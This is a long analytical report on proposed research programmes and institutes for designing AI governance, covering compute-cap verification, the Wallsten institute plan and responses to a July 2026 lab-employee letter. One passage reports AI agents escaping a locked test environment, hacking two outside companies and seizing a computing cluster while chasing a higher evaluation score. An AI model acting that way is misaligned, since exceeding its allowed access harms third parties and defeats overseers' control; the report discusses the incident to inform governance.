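# Large dedicated research programmes for AI governance and institutional design

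## What a mission-style programme on AI governance would be

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies and agreements through which governments, companies and international organisations control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Large parts of it do not exist yet. One proposal is to develop the missing parts through a mission-style programme, a research effort with its own budget and staff, one stated task, and a leader answerable for the result. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. Both had to deliver a machine, whereas a governance programme would have to deliver a workable institution, or at least the plan for one. It is far from obvious that the same form of organisation suits that job. The economist Richard Nelson raised this doubt about Apollo long before anyone applied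 it to AI.

Institutional design means deciding the rules, powers, membership, funding and procedures of an organisation or agreement before it is created or when it is reformed. Suppose, for example, that several governments want to cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and want a body that can check whether everyone keeps to the cap.

### A body that verifies a limit on training runs

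*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly detailed attempt at this task. It contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetical operations performed by a chip), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times the limit. Because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, the coalition can verify compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and sending inspectors to data centres.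 Nobody may gather more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A designer has to check how these numbers interact. Very roughly, an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second when it trains a model at low numerical precision, so the largest legal unmonitored cluster, with 16 of them, performs 1.6 × 10^16. It would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, which is reassuring, but only about a week to reach 10^22, the threshold above which every run requires approval. The rules would therefore require approval for some runs that nobody monitors. This gap may well be harmless, but somebody has to decide whether it is and be ready to defend that decision to a government whose rival owns many small clusters.

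Part of the work is engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two jobs: checking that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and checking that there is no large-scale undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent ways to do this. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, either taps on the network between chips or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the hardware methods until research on them has advanced a good deal.

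The rest of the work is institutional, and the institutional and technical literatures each rely on work that the other has not finished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the technical options and covers several proposals, including Haydn Belfield's plan for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It concludes that all these plans depend on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers the engineering side, sets institutional details aside as outside its focus.

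Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that gives authority to an Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China and can admit more members, while a technical body coordinates the restrictions and checks. They keep the council small so that it can amend the agreement quickly as better algorithms make a model trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable every year. But a council of two presumably deadlocks whenever its members disagree, including when one of them is suspected of a violation. Somebody also has to settle what inspectors do with an ambiguous finding, who pays them, and how they examine a company's model without being able to steal it. Baker and colleagues add that some devices that can check a chip can also switch it off, so they suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

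Governments have begun to ask for an international AI institution without saying what it would look like. In September 2026 leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In one sentence, it invites UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Where the institution would sit is also undecided. In remarks to Politico that the Greek news site Enikos relayed in *AI*, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, preferred something like the IAEA within the UN but did not want to insist on the UN, in case that alone put some states off, and Norway's prime minister hoped that the G7 and G20 would take the matter up. A design programme would draft a charter for the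 institution, or preferably several competing charters, with the reasons for and against each.

### How big the Manhattan Project and Apollo were

Using these names implies a large programme, but a politician who promises "a Manhattan Project" could honestly mean either of two very different amounts. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts both programmes at about 0.4 per cent of American gross domestic product a year, which it equates to $100 billion today. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) puts the whole Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars. The figures are compatible because the smaller one adjusts the project's original cost for inflation, while the larger one is one year's spending at the same share of today's much larger economy.

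The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a goal that could be stated in one sentence. The Manhattan Project had to produce an atomic bomb, and it took about as long as America's war did. Apollo had to put a crew on the Moon and bring it home before the 1960s ended. Most of the people the two projects employed were not scientists. They built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, or the rockets and launch sites, and most of the money went to this work.

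Planning a verification body would require lawyers, engineers, former inspectors and diplomats, plus some test equipment if the programme takes on the hardware as well, but no industrial plant. A hundred such people for five years, at an assumed $300,000 each per year, would cost $150 million, well under one per cent of that $24 billion. That would be a very large budget for policy research but a tiny one next to Apollo's, so the comparison with the two programmes has to rest almost entirely on their form (one task, one leader, a deadline) rather than their budgets.

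### Four different projects with the same names

A search for "a Manhattan Project for AI" mostly turns up plans to build the technology. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a plan its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The government would give multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would give the project a "DX" rating, a defence procurement label that confers national priority. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

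Chessen and Martell answered that Apollo was the better template. They argued that a secret, military programme would concentrate power, lose the public's trust and invite a race with China that the United States might not win. They wanted an open, civilian effort covering education, practical applications, safety research, data, energy and, last, careful diplomacy towards China. The two sides disagree about how to lead in AGI, and neither plan aims to produce an institution to govern it.

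Making AI technically safe is a separate ambition, and Samuel Hammond's 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation is the best-known case for giving it a Manhattan Project. Hammond wanted the government to compel the leading AI companies into a joint venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The venture would have five functions:

1. coordinate the companies, which would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
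2. speed up the construction of secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks;
3. make the companies collaborate on safety research, and require them to train and test risky models in those secure facilities;
4. open large models to outside researchers who want to study their inner workings;
5. give the government a platform for training models of its own.

Hammond wanted to build models more powerful than companies could justify commercially, so that researchers could learn what such models do years before they reached the market. He did not want to slow development, but his plan includes some institutional design. It would divide research into green, orange and red tiers and confine red work to government sites. Negotiations with expert input would set the boundaries between tiers. Hammond allows that a computing threshold could mark these boundaries and that it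 would have to change as training methods improved. A governance programme would start with the questions of who negotiates, who changes the threshold and who hears appeals.

"CERN for AI" usually means a shared laboratory, named after the particle-physics centre near Geneva that European states fund jointly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a blueprint for one that would do fundamental work on reliable AI and build advanced systems from it, at a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. The institutional design is thorough, covering mission, research areas, research structure, governance, membership, funding and legal basis. A board of member states would have ultimate control, with two independent expert boards beside it. The laboratory would be set up as a Joint Undertaking, a kind of partnership body that Article 187 of the EU's founding treaties allows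 the Union to create for research. It would decide what its own staff build but have no authority over what a company in California or Hangzhou builds.

The remaining project is to design the institutions that govern AI, and the rest of this report is about that. It overlaps somewhat with the others. For example, a programme to design a verification body might well employ chip engineers, because the body needs hardware that works. It differs from the others in what it produces, which is a statute, a charter, a treaty text or a set of procedures that someone with authority can adopt.

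### Assessment bodies

The UN has set up an assessment body for AI, a panel that summarises existing research for governments. It does not produce new designs, so it is not a mission-style programme. The panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, now in its seventh round of reports, which reviews published climate research and has a rule of informing policy without prescribing it. The International AI Safety Report, which experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does something similar for advanced AI. Its second edition came out in February 2026.

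The newest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established it in August 2025, together with an annual forum for states called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, and its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included in the first report, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That report, the panel's *Preliminary Report*, was published on 1 July 2026 and covers seven fields, from the science of AI to its management and governance. The next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

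A consensus rule is sensible for a panel that has to tell 193 governments what the evidence is, but it would be nearly useless for design. Informed people disagree, and will go on disagreeing, about whether the verifying body should have a council of two or two hundred. A designer's job is to choose, or to set out the choices clearly enough for somebody else to choose. An assessment panel that began to draft treaties would also put its scientific credibility and political legitimacy at risk. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels depend on a fragile balance between the two.

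The Dialogue does not fill the gap either. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the second Dialogue had new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea. Their task is to hold consultations among governments and reach "common understandings on priority areas" in time for a UN review in September 2027. The first co-chairs had reported that states still disagreed about which institutional forms AI governance should take. Neither the UN's panel, which provides evidence, nor the Dialogue, where states negotiate, has the job of drafting those forms.

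A task force, a temporary group with a specific question to answer by a set date, can fall on either side of this line, since some only report on a problem while others draft legislation to address it.

### Six questions for every case

Earlier attempts to use concentrated research on problems of this kind differ in almost everything, and six questions make them comparable.

The Manhattan Project had a client with the authority to adopt what it produced, a government that wanted the bomb. A cap on training runs would need at least Washington and Beijing, and neither signed the September call. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing but argue for preparing the text anyway, so that it is ready when leaders want it. This argument has some merit, since Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks after which even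 rivals cooperated fairly quickly. The risk is that a design made without a particular client will not suit any government when leaders do want one.

The people involved disagree about the goal. Hammond wants to master powerful AI by building it early, Scher and colleagues want to stop it, and Chessen and Martell want America to lead in it, so a verification body means something different to each. Such disagreement encourages mandate drift, in which a programme gradually moves from its original question to one that is easier to measure or safer to ask. Researchers can reasonably choose the measurable question if they do so openly, but the programme drifts if everyone forgets that it was a stand-in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes such a choice openly. It explains that banning dangerous AI as such is intractable for now, because people understand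 the dangers poorly, and that large training runs serve as a stand-in.

The programme's success would be harder to test than that of a bomb project, where the bomb either explodes or does not. Some parts of a verification scheme can be tested that directly, since a hired team can try to cheat the sensors, and Baker and colleagues recommend both trials of that kind and pilot programmes. They also concede that even perfect proof that a model stayed under some number of operations would not show whether that limit protects anybody. Existing rules give little help with this question. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), an account of the UN panel's findings, reports that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines are in circulation and that people have rarely tested whether they work.

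An effort's size and duration both matter, but total spending can be a misleading measure of size, because a small group with one task may do more than hundreds of grant recipients who share a larger sum. The source of funding is also important. Some governance research is funded by a set-aside, a fixed share of a technical programme's budget reserved for studying its social consequences. Researchers who depend on a set-aside work inside the programme that they may need to criticise.

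Was the programme's output used in an actual decision, law, treaty or organisation? Citations, briefings and polite receptions do not count as uptake. Partial uptake does count, and is probably the most common case. For example, a government might adopt the inspection procedure but not the voting rule.

The last and hardest question is what would probably have happened without the programme. If the United States and China one day agree on a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues might deserve the credit, or the negotiators' staff might have chosen the same round number from the same public data on training runs. The case for influence would be much stronger if the treaty also contained that exemption for clusters of up to 16 chips, because an unusual feature is better evidence than an obvious one.

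## Proposals for a dedicated institute or agency

People who have proposed a dedicated body for AI governance disagree about what is missing. Some want better concepts, some want money for design work, and others want an organisation that starts before governments have agreed on anything. The most detailed plan is *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), by Scott Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. It proposes an independent research institute with about fourteen resident scholars, a budget of about $12 million a year and a horizon of a decade or more.

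Wallsten thinks AI governance lacks analysis more than political will. People who work on it do not even share a vocabulary. "AI safety" can mean research on making systems pursue the goals their makers intend, tests for dangerous capabilities, ordinary reliability engineering, or the design of institutions to govern AI, so summit delegates who all call for more of it may want different things. He proposes an institute modelled on the RAND Corporation, the American research organisation whose analysts spent roughly fifteen years building the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, including terms such as deterrence and second-strike capability. The institute would study how frontier AI develops and how states and companies compete over it, leaving particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes and medical software, to existing laws and agencies.

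### Wallsten's three gaps and his research agenda

Very little research measures whether governance changes what AI companies do. Wallsten cites an early scoring of companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, which showed that some firms kept them much better than others. He also cites an analysis finding that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, lets the chief executive override safety decisions. Small teams did this work as occasional projects. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025, but the International AI Safety Report could not establish whether the frameworks reduce risk.

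Wallsten acknowledges that researchers have catalogued many verification methods, though nobody has validated them as working systems. He finds much less research on which methods rival governments and companies would accept. Designers need to know this too, because even the best sensor is useless if no state will allow it to be installed.

Wallsten considers the lack of good models of AI competition the most serious gap. In the standard formal model, Stuart Armstrong's "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), several teams race to build advanced AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. Later work looks at how sharing or withholding safety information changes the race. But nobody has based these models on data, and unlike deterrence theory, they do not give ministers terms for thinking through a crisis.

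The institute would therefore start by defining terms, which Wallsten calls building a "shared strategic grammar" and regards as the central intellectual contribution. It would have to specify how frontier development creates risks that markets and national regulation cannot handle, and when international coordination does more than add transaction costs. The rest of the agenda consists of questions that scholars could put to history, to data or to a formal model:

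- Which governance regimes, for any technology, have changed how that technology developed?
- Can partial verification, such as tracking chips and electricity use, support a partial agreement?
- What does strategic stability mean when a rival can copy a capability within hours and many of the actors are not states?
- When does competition itself produce safety, for example because several developers leave no single point of failure?
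- When do interventions backfire, as when export controls push a rival to make its own chips?
- Which risks can governments control while AI is under development, and which call for better defences instead?

Wallsten would be content if the scholars concluded that society should simply adapt to some of the risks. He describes four main products: an annual assessment of whether companies' safety frameworks constrain their behaviour, a library of formal models of AI competition, scenario analyses for regulators and legislators, and investigations that give everyone the same facts after a governance failure. All of them would help someone designing a verification body, though none is a charter for one. Wallsten says explicitly that the institute would produce analysis and hold no authority.

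### The Santa Fe Institute as a model

Wallsten models his proposed institute on the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory, including Murray Gell-Mann and George Cowan, founded in 1984 to work on complex problems across disciplines. By his account, the Santa Fe Institute has a small resident faculty, a large network of affiliates who keep their jobs elsewhere, and corporate partners who pay for access to ideas without directing the research. Its founders began with a summer workshop and raised money once it had produced something.

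The new institute would have ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers, plus 20 to 30 visitors a year who would each stay for three to six months. With editors and administrators, the permanent staff would come to 26. The scholars would choose their own questions within the agenda and would have no manager. The director would pick the people and judge whether their work was good enough.

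This freedom fits badly with Wallsten's own warning that clever people will do clever work on questions that may not matter if they lack the kind of single aim that the nuclear strategists had, which was to make catastrophic war as unlikely as possible. AI governance has no agreed aim. It is not obvious that fourteen people each following their own interests would find one, and the director, who could impose one, is not supposed to direct research. The plan has the budget and staff of a mission-style programme, but lacks a single task and a leader who answers for the result. Wallsten compares it to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

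The proposed institute also lacks a specific client. RAND served government agencies, whereas this institute would serve anyone with a decision to make. The Santa Fe Institute is not a model for this because it avoids policy on principle, as Wallsten acknowledges. He adds workshops for officials and company scientists, and a senior editor who would work on the papers so that policy advisers could read them directly. One other person, with no team, would track pending decisions and send the relevant papers to the people making them. That post would cost $250,000, about 2 per cent of the budget.

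Wallsten also wants the institute to be far from Washington and Brussels, because he thinks scholars who live near politicians start to network with them and lose their independence. He may well be right, but a distant institute with one person in charge of delivery and no client will probably struggle to get its work used.

### An endowment from AI companies

The money would come largely from the leading AI companies. An irrevocable endowment of $250 million would provide $12.5 million a year at a 5 per cent draw. The donors would have no board seats and no veto. Wallsten cites Meta's Oversight Board as a precedent. The board reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, and Meta funded it through an irrevocable trust of $280 million.

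An irrevocable trust removes the threat of withdrawal, which is a large part of what makes company funding dangerous. It offers less protection during the founding years. Wallsten cites research that found political influence on American agencies to be strongest when they are created, and he accepts that his founders would be no exception. He would also run the endowment campaign during the first two years of operation, using early results to win over donors. The scholars would therefore be grading companies' safety frameworks while waiting for money from those same companies.

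Wallsten's case for the institute's independence depends on an endowment, but his budget assumes no endowment income. He suggests a mixture of foundation grants, government research grants, membership fees and perhaps a $50 million endowment, which would cover about a fifth of the costs. The history of the Santa Fe Institute, which he takes as his model, explains his caution. Its founders hoped for a $300 million endowment but apparently never obtained one that would secure its independence, and four decades later it operates on $9–11 million a year with recurring deficits. An institute that has to raise $12 million every year would have to keep satisfying its funders.

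### The five-year test

Wallsten wants the founders to revise or abandon the design if, after five years, nobody can show that the research has informed at least one decision by a government, a regulator or a company. People with no stake in the institute's survival would judge whether it had met this test. Under his schedule, the institute would spend $3–5 million in the first year, $6–9 million in each of the next two and $10–12 million in each of the two after that, for a total of $35–47 million before the review.

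He deserves credit for setting a test, but it is probably the wrong one. "Informed" is a weak standard, since the institute might pass if an official cited one of its papers in support of a decision already made. The test also comes early. The institute reaches full strength only in its fourth or fifth year, and the nuclear strategists, by his account, needed fifteen, so a good institute could fail simply because it is young. A better test would come later and require more, such as one rule or procedure adopted by the eighth year that officials would not obviously have chosen anyway. The founders would also have to decide in advance who receives the $250 million if the institute closes, since no donor can reclaim it.

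### Wallsten's case against himself

Wallsten discusses objections under the heading "Why This Might Be Wrong", including that heavy regulation of AI development can entrench large companies, which can afford to comply and can use talk of safety to shape the rules. This is an argument against certain policies, and he reasonably responds by adding the question of when rules backfire to the research agenda. The objection applies more strongly to the institute's own endowment, which would come from the same large companies.

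Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that controlling AI through computing power would mean controlling all distributed computing, which may be impossible across borders and unacceptable even where it is possible. Evasion of American export controls on chips gives this argument some support. Wallsten reports that at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China after April 2025, and that an operation in December 2025 exposed a $160 million smuggling network. If Mueller is right, part of the research agenda will fail, but an institute that established this early could save governments years of negotiating a cap that nobody could enforce.

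A more damaging objection is that suitable designs may already exist. Robert Trager and colleagues would adapt the arrangements for aviation and shipping, where countries have a reason to comply because market access depends on certification. Mauricio Baker argues that AI's reliance on chips and supply chains gives inspectors something physical to check, as in arms control. If they are right, the money should go to implementing known designs. Wallsten replies that nobody understands AI competition well enough to know which design to adapt, but he admits that this premise is contestable, which weakens his reply considerably. A trial inspection of a few data centres might show within a year or two whether a design borrowed from arms control works, while answering the same question with a theory of AI competition could take much longer.

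Other critics prefer several overlapping bodies to one. Wallsten answers that such bodies need common concepts before they can coordinate, and that the field has too few good people to staff several institutes at once. The shortage is probably real, but it also means that hiring fourteen scholars who meet his standard would take them from existing groups. The visiting programme reduces this loss but does not eliminate it.

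Wallsten ends with the bluntest objection: "If you cannot define the problem, maybe there is not one." On this view, nuclear weapons posed a definite threat from a few states, whereas AI has millions of users and a full range of good and bad outcomes. Societies might govern it as they governed the internet, through standards bodies, markets and patchy law. Wallsten points out that the internet also produced failures that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct.

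His general answer to all of this is that the institute is a good bet, because an unnecessary one would waste about $12 million a year, while the lack of a necessary one could cost far more. The same is true of almost any cheap institute with a serious purpose, so it is no reason to prefer this one. He would need to show that fourteen unmanaged scholars are likely to produce the missing concepts and that existing centres, given the same money, are not. His evidence for this is mainly RAND, and he concedes that nobody knows whether the concepts of nuclear strategy would have emerged without it.

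### Is a decade too long?

Wallsten rejects the periodic assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as too slow a model for AI. Yet the institute he proposes would not have its basic frameworks ready until its fourth or fifth year, which would be around 2031 if it started in 2027.

AI may have advanced a good deal by then. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank the Institute for Progress, note that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems to take over AI research completely by 2028. They also cite a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI systems will do more than 99 per cent of the tasks in AI research by 2032. On the figures the report uses, the length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate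 it would grow several hundredfold in five years, and other estimates of the rate are faster.

A slow institute could miss important decisions, and waiting for it could also do harm. Wallsten cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes regulation as a race between officials who are learning about an industry and an industry that is gaining political power. The longer officials delay in order to learn, the less they can do. This argument is awkward support for ten years of foundational research. AI tools might speed up the modelling, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether a rule changed companies' behaviour.

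Wallsten replies that speed makes the work more urgent, because rules written for one generation of models become outdated while the capacity to evaluate and adapt remains useful. This is convincing for part of the agenda. Two rivals who cannot see each other's progress have much the same reasons for fear with 2031 models as with 2026 models. A rapid acceleration is also not certain. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about how likely it was. The Institute for Progress adds that Epoch AI, which measures AI capabilities independently, saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

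A ten-year institute therefore makes most sense if AI research speeds up gradually. If the companies are right about 2028, somebody has to write usable procedures within a year or two, using whatever concepts are available. Wallsten could meet much of the objection by moving the assessments of company frameworks and the investigations of failures to the first year, since they need little new theory and a staff of four could begin them.

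### Could the institute work without access to models?

Wallsten says that the institute should not need access to proprietary models, training data or large computing clusters. He observes that the leading nuclear strategists Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter needed to know roughly how destructive the weapons were, how fast they would arrive and what the actors wanted, but did not need enriched uranium. He adds that researchers who need access come to depend on the goodwill of the companies they study.

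Four months after he published this, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Institute for Progress says that several copies of unreleased models worked together and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters in the process. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

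Without access to a company, an economist can still study why competitive pressure might lead it to test its agents carelessly, and what penalty would make it more careful. But Wallsten lists investigations of failures among the institute's products, and anyone investigating this failure would need logs and interviews with staff. The annual assessment would also need access, because much of the behaviour that a company's published safety framework should constrain takes place inside the company, on models that outsiders have never seen. The Institute for Progress notes that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident.

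The comparison with Schelling supports the opposite conclusion. He could work without uranium because he knew the broad facts about nuclear weapons. The equivalent facts about AI are how capable unreleased models are and how often they do things nobody asked them to do, and companies hold most of this information. The July incident may also require changes to the theory, since a model of competition in which only states and companies act doesn't account for AI agents that attack a third party on their own initiative.

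A narrower version of Wallsten's claim holds. The institute can do without model weights and large computers, but it needs records, and ideally a legal right to them so that it does not rely on goodwill. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but an outside institute would benefit only if it could read the reports.

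### Mulgan's ARIA for social issues

Wallsten's scholars would analyse institutions and leave the design to others. Geoff Mulgan, a British writer on public policy and former government adviser, thinks hardly any social scientists design them. His essay *An ARIA for social issues?* is named after Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has about £1 billion to spend on speculative science and technology. He asks why there is no equivalent for social problems. The essay is about social science in general, and he discusses AI mainly as a research tool.

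Mulgan divides research according to whether it diagnoses what exists or prescribes something new, and whether it is incremental, looking perhaps two or three years ahead, or radical, looking decades ahead. This produces four quadrants:

| | Diagnosis | Prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Analysis of present problems, where most social scientists work | Modest policy options and guidance for professions |
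| Radical | Broad critiques of the economic or political order | Designs for institutions decades from now, where almost nobody works |

He suggests comparing the number of journal articles about the last 50 years with the number about options for the next 50. He says most people who have tried this put the ratio at about 100 to 1, although a precise count is difficult. Younger researchers tell him that speculative design would threaten their careers, and he finds that peer reviewers almost always reject it.

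Mulgan's main example is institutional design, which he works on with The Institutional Architecture Lab. He observes that Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues won a Nobel Prize for showing how much institutions matter to prosperity, but have done no comparable work on which institutions to build next. As far as Mulgan and his colleagues can see, no social science funder pays for institutional design. This is only partly true for AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European laboratory are both institutional design work that received funding. But both came from organisations outside universities, which fits Mulgan's complaint about academic social science.

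Mulgan thinks a social ARIA could start with £10–20 million. It would fund teams of university researchers and outside innovators, free them from the usual peer review, and test their ideas through experiments and pilots. The sum is small compared with the American government's Tech Labs programme, which he puts at $30–50 million per team.

He expects people to object that any design for society is political. He agrees, and says that funders should ensure a reasonable ideological spread, as they should for ARIA's own work on geoengineering. This is a good answer for a funder with many small projects, but it is less useful to a government that wants one charter for one AI agency, because a charter either gives the agency power to stop a training run or does not. It would be sensible to fund rival teams, including one that opposes having an agency at all.

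A reader raised a different objection in a comment under the essay. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted the next century's growth in productivity well, but he also expected that people would work fifteen hours a week and come to see the love of money as an illness. If even Keynes was so wrong about how society would respond, the reader implies, nobody should expect much from long-range speculation. This objection applies to designs that depend on a forecast of how people will live in 2080, but much less to a procedure for inspecting data centres, which a government can try out and amend.

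Another comment may be harder to answer. The commenter says that Britain's main social science funder already pays for a Productivity Institute with a remit to propose solutions, and that the experts' proposals are almost always banal. If so, funding design will not be enough unless somebody also works out how to choose the designers.

### An interim institution paid for by philanthropists

Mulgan wants funders to pay for designs, whereas Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, want them to pay for the institution itself, which would work out its design as it operates. David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta. Anamitra Deb runs the responsible technology programme at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. They propose that one or more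 donors give tens of millions of dollars to run an interim body for three years, with 50 to 60 experts working full-time in one place. Their estimate is realistic for staff costs, which would be about $45–54 million over the three years at the $300,000 per person per year assumed earlier for a design programme.

They have two reasons for going ahead without governments. Negotiating an intergovernmental body could take years or even decades, while companies release new systems all the time. Governments also hesitate to restrain themselves before they know that others will do the same. A foundation, by contrast, can decide quickly and afford to lose its money.

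The interim body's first task would be to help any legislature or regulator writing AI rules, by providing lawyers, engineers, translators and advice on legislative strategy, and to steer the resulting laws towards compatibility. It would also develop systems before any law required their use, such as a global system for licensing and registering AI systems. The staff would work out every detail and test it, so that the first country to make licensing compulsory could adopt a tested scheme. The body would also develop methods of monitoring harms and common technical standards, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, and provide shared computing for researchers and public courses on AI. The staff would record what succeeded and what failed throughout, and recommend a successor at the end. The body could then pass to the United Nations.

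Prototypes of this kind would answer some design questions well. Staff at a trial licensing office would soon find out if a form was ambiguous or if they could not tell a model from a modified copy of another. They would learn much less about compliance, because the companies that a licensing law has to catch would not volunteer for a trial.

The long list of tasks is a bigger weakness. Sixty people could probably build a licensing prototype in three years, or run a good advice service for legislators. They could hardly do both while also coordinating standards bodies and acquiring computing power for the world's researchers. The computing power alone could easily use up the whole budget. The mandate would probably drift towards whichever tasks bring quick recognition. A single product due by a set date would be much closer to a mission-style programme.

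Harris and Deb rely heavily on the example of Ted Turner, the media owner who pledged $1 billion to the United Nations in 1997, when the United States was withholding its dues. The gift led to a foundation that has since channelled hundreds of millions of dollars more to UN agencies. But Turner was funding an organisation that governments had created and still controlled, and UN officials decide how the foundation's contributions are used. The interim institution would begin without a mandate from governments. Its founders would choose the staff, the staff would help to write national laws, and the UN would become involved later. Harris and Deb recognise this problem, so they call the institution "interim" and call for checks on the funders' power. However, they do not specify in any detail what these checks would be, which is the first thing a sceptical government would ask.

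### The July 2026 letter and an itemised response

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a version with 1,224 signatories, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories say that no company or country dares to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause.

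This request from people who build the technology is for something very like the subject of this report, but it contains almost no design. It names a sponsor but no budget, members, leader, deadline or host organisation, and it describes no governance tools. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. A specific plan would presumably have lost the signatures of people who preferred a different one, but without one, a government that wanted to accept the request would not know what it was agreeing to.

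Fist, Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress replied on 6 August with 23 recommendations. They complain that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies, so they first define it as a scheme in which government and industry identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power out of that research and into safety work, protection for society or wider use of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

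The recommendations have to meet five criteria. Each should:

1. target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared automation never arrives;
4. avoid putting careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

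These criteria suit authors who have doubts about pacing itself. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for a general audience, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

Seven of the recommendations concern the American lead in AI, six concern verification technology and three concern the government's own capacity. Two each concern transparency, society's resilience and international cooperation, and one concerns a risk strategy. The largest institutional recommendation is for Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body in the Department of Commerce that tests AI models for the American government. The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI. CAISI would also lead a consortium with industry to build verification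 devices, test them on real hardware and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. The proposed funding is far more than Wallsten's $12 million, and unlike his plan, this one includes a client that could act on the results.

The Institute for Progress therefore has a fairly concrete programme for the technical tools that the signatories wanted, but less on the governance tools. CAISI would write guidelines covering risk thresholds, the level of human oversight and a plan for moving resources once a company crosses a threshold. The guidelines would be useful, and the Institute for Progress expects government and industry to learn a good deal just from planning together. But somebody must also decide whether a company has crossed a threshold, hear its appeal and deal with a foreign company that ignores the finding. Neither of the two recommendations on cooperation would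 create an international body to do this. One would have America work on joint guidelines with China and prepare verification measures through their existing dialogue, and the other would have national AI institutes collaborate.

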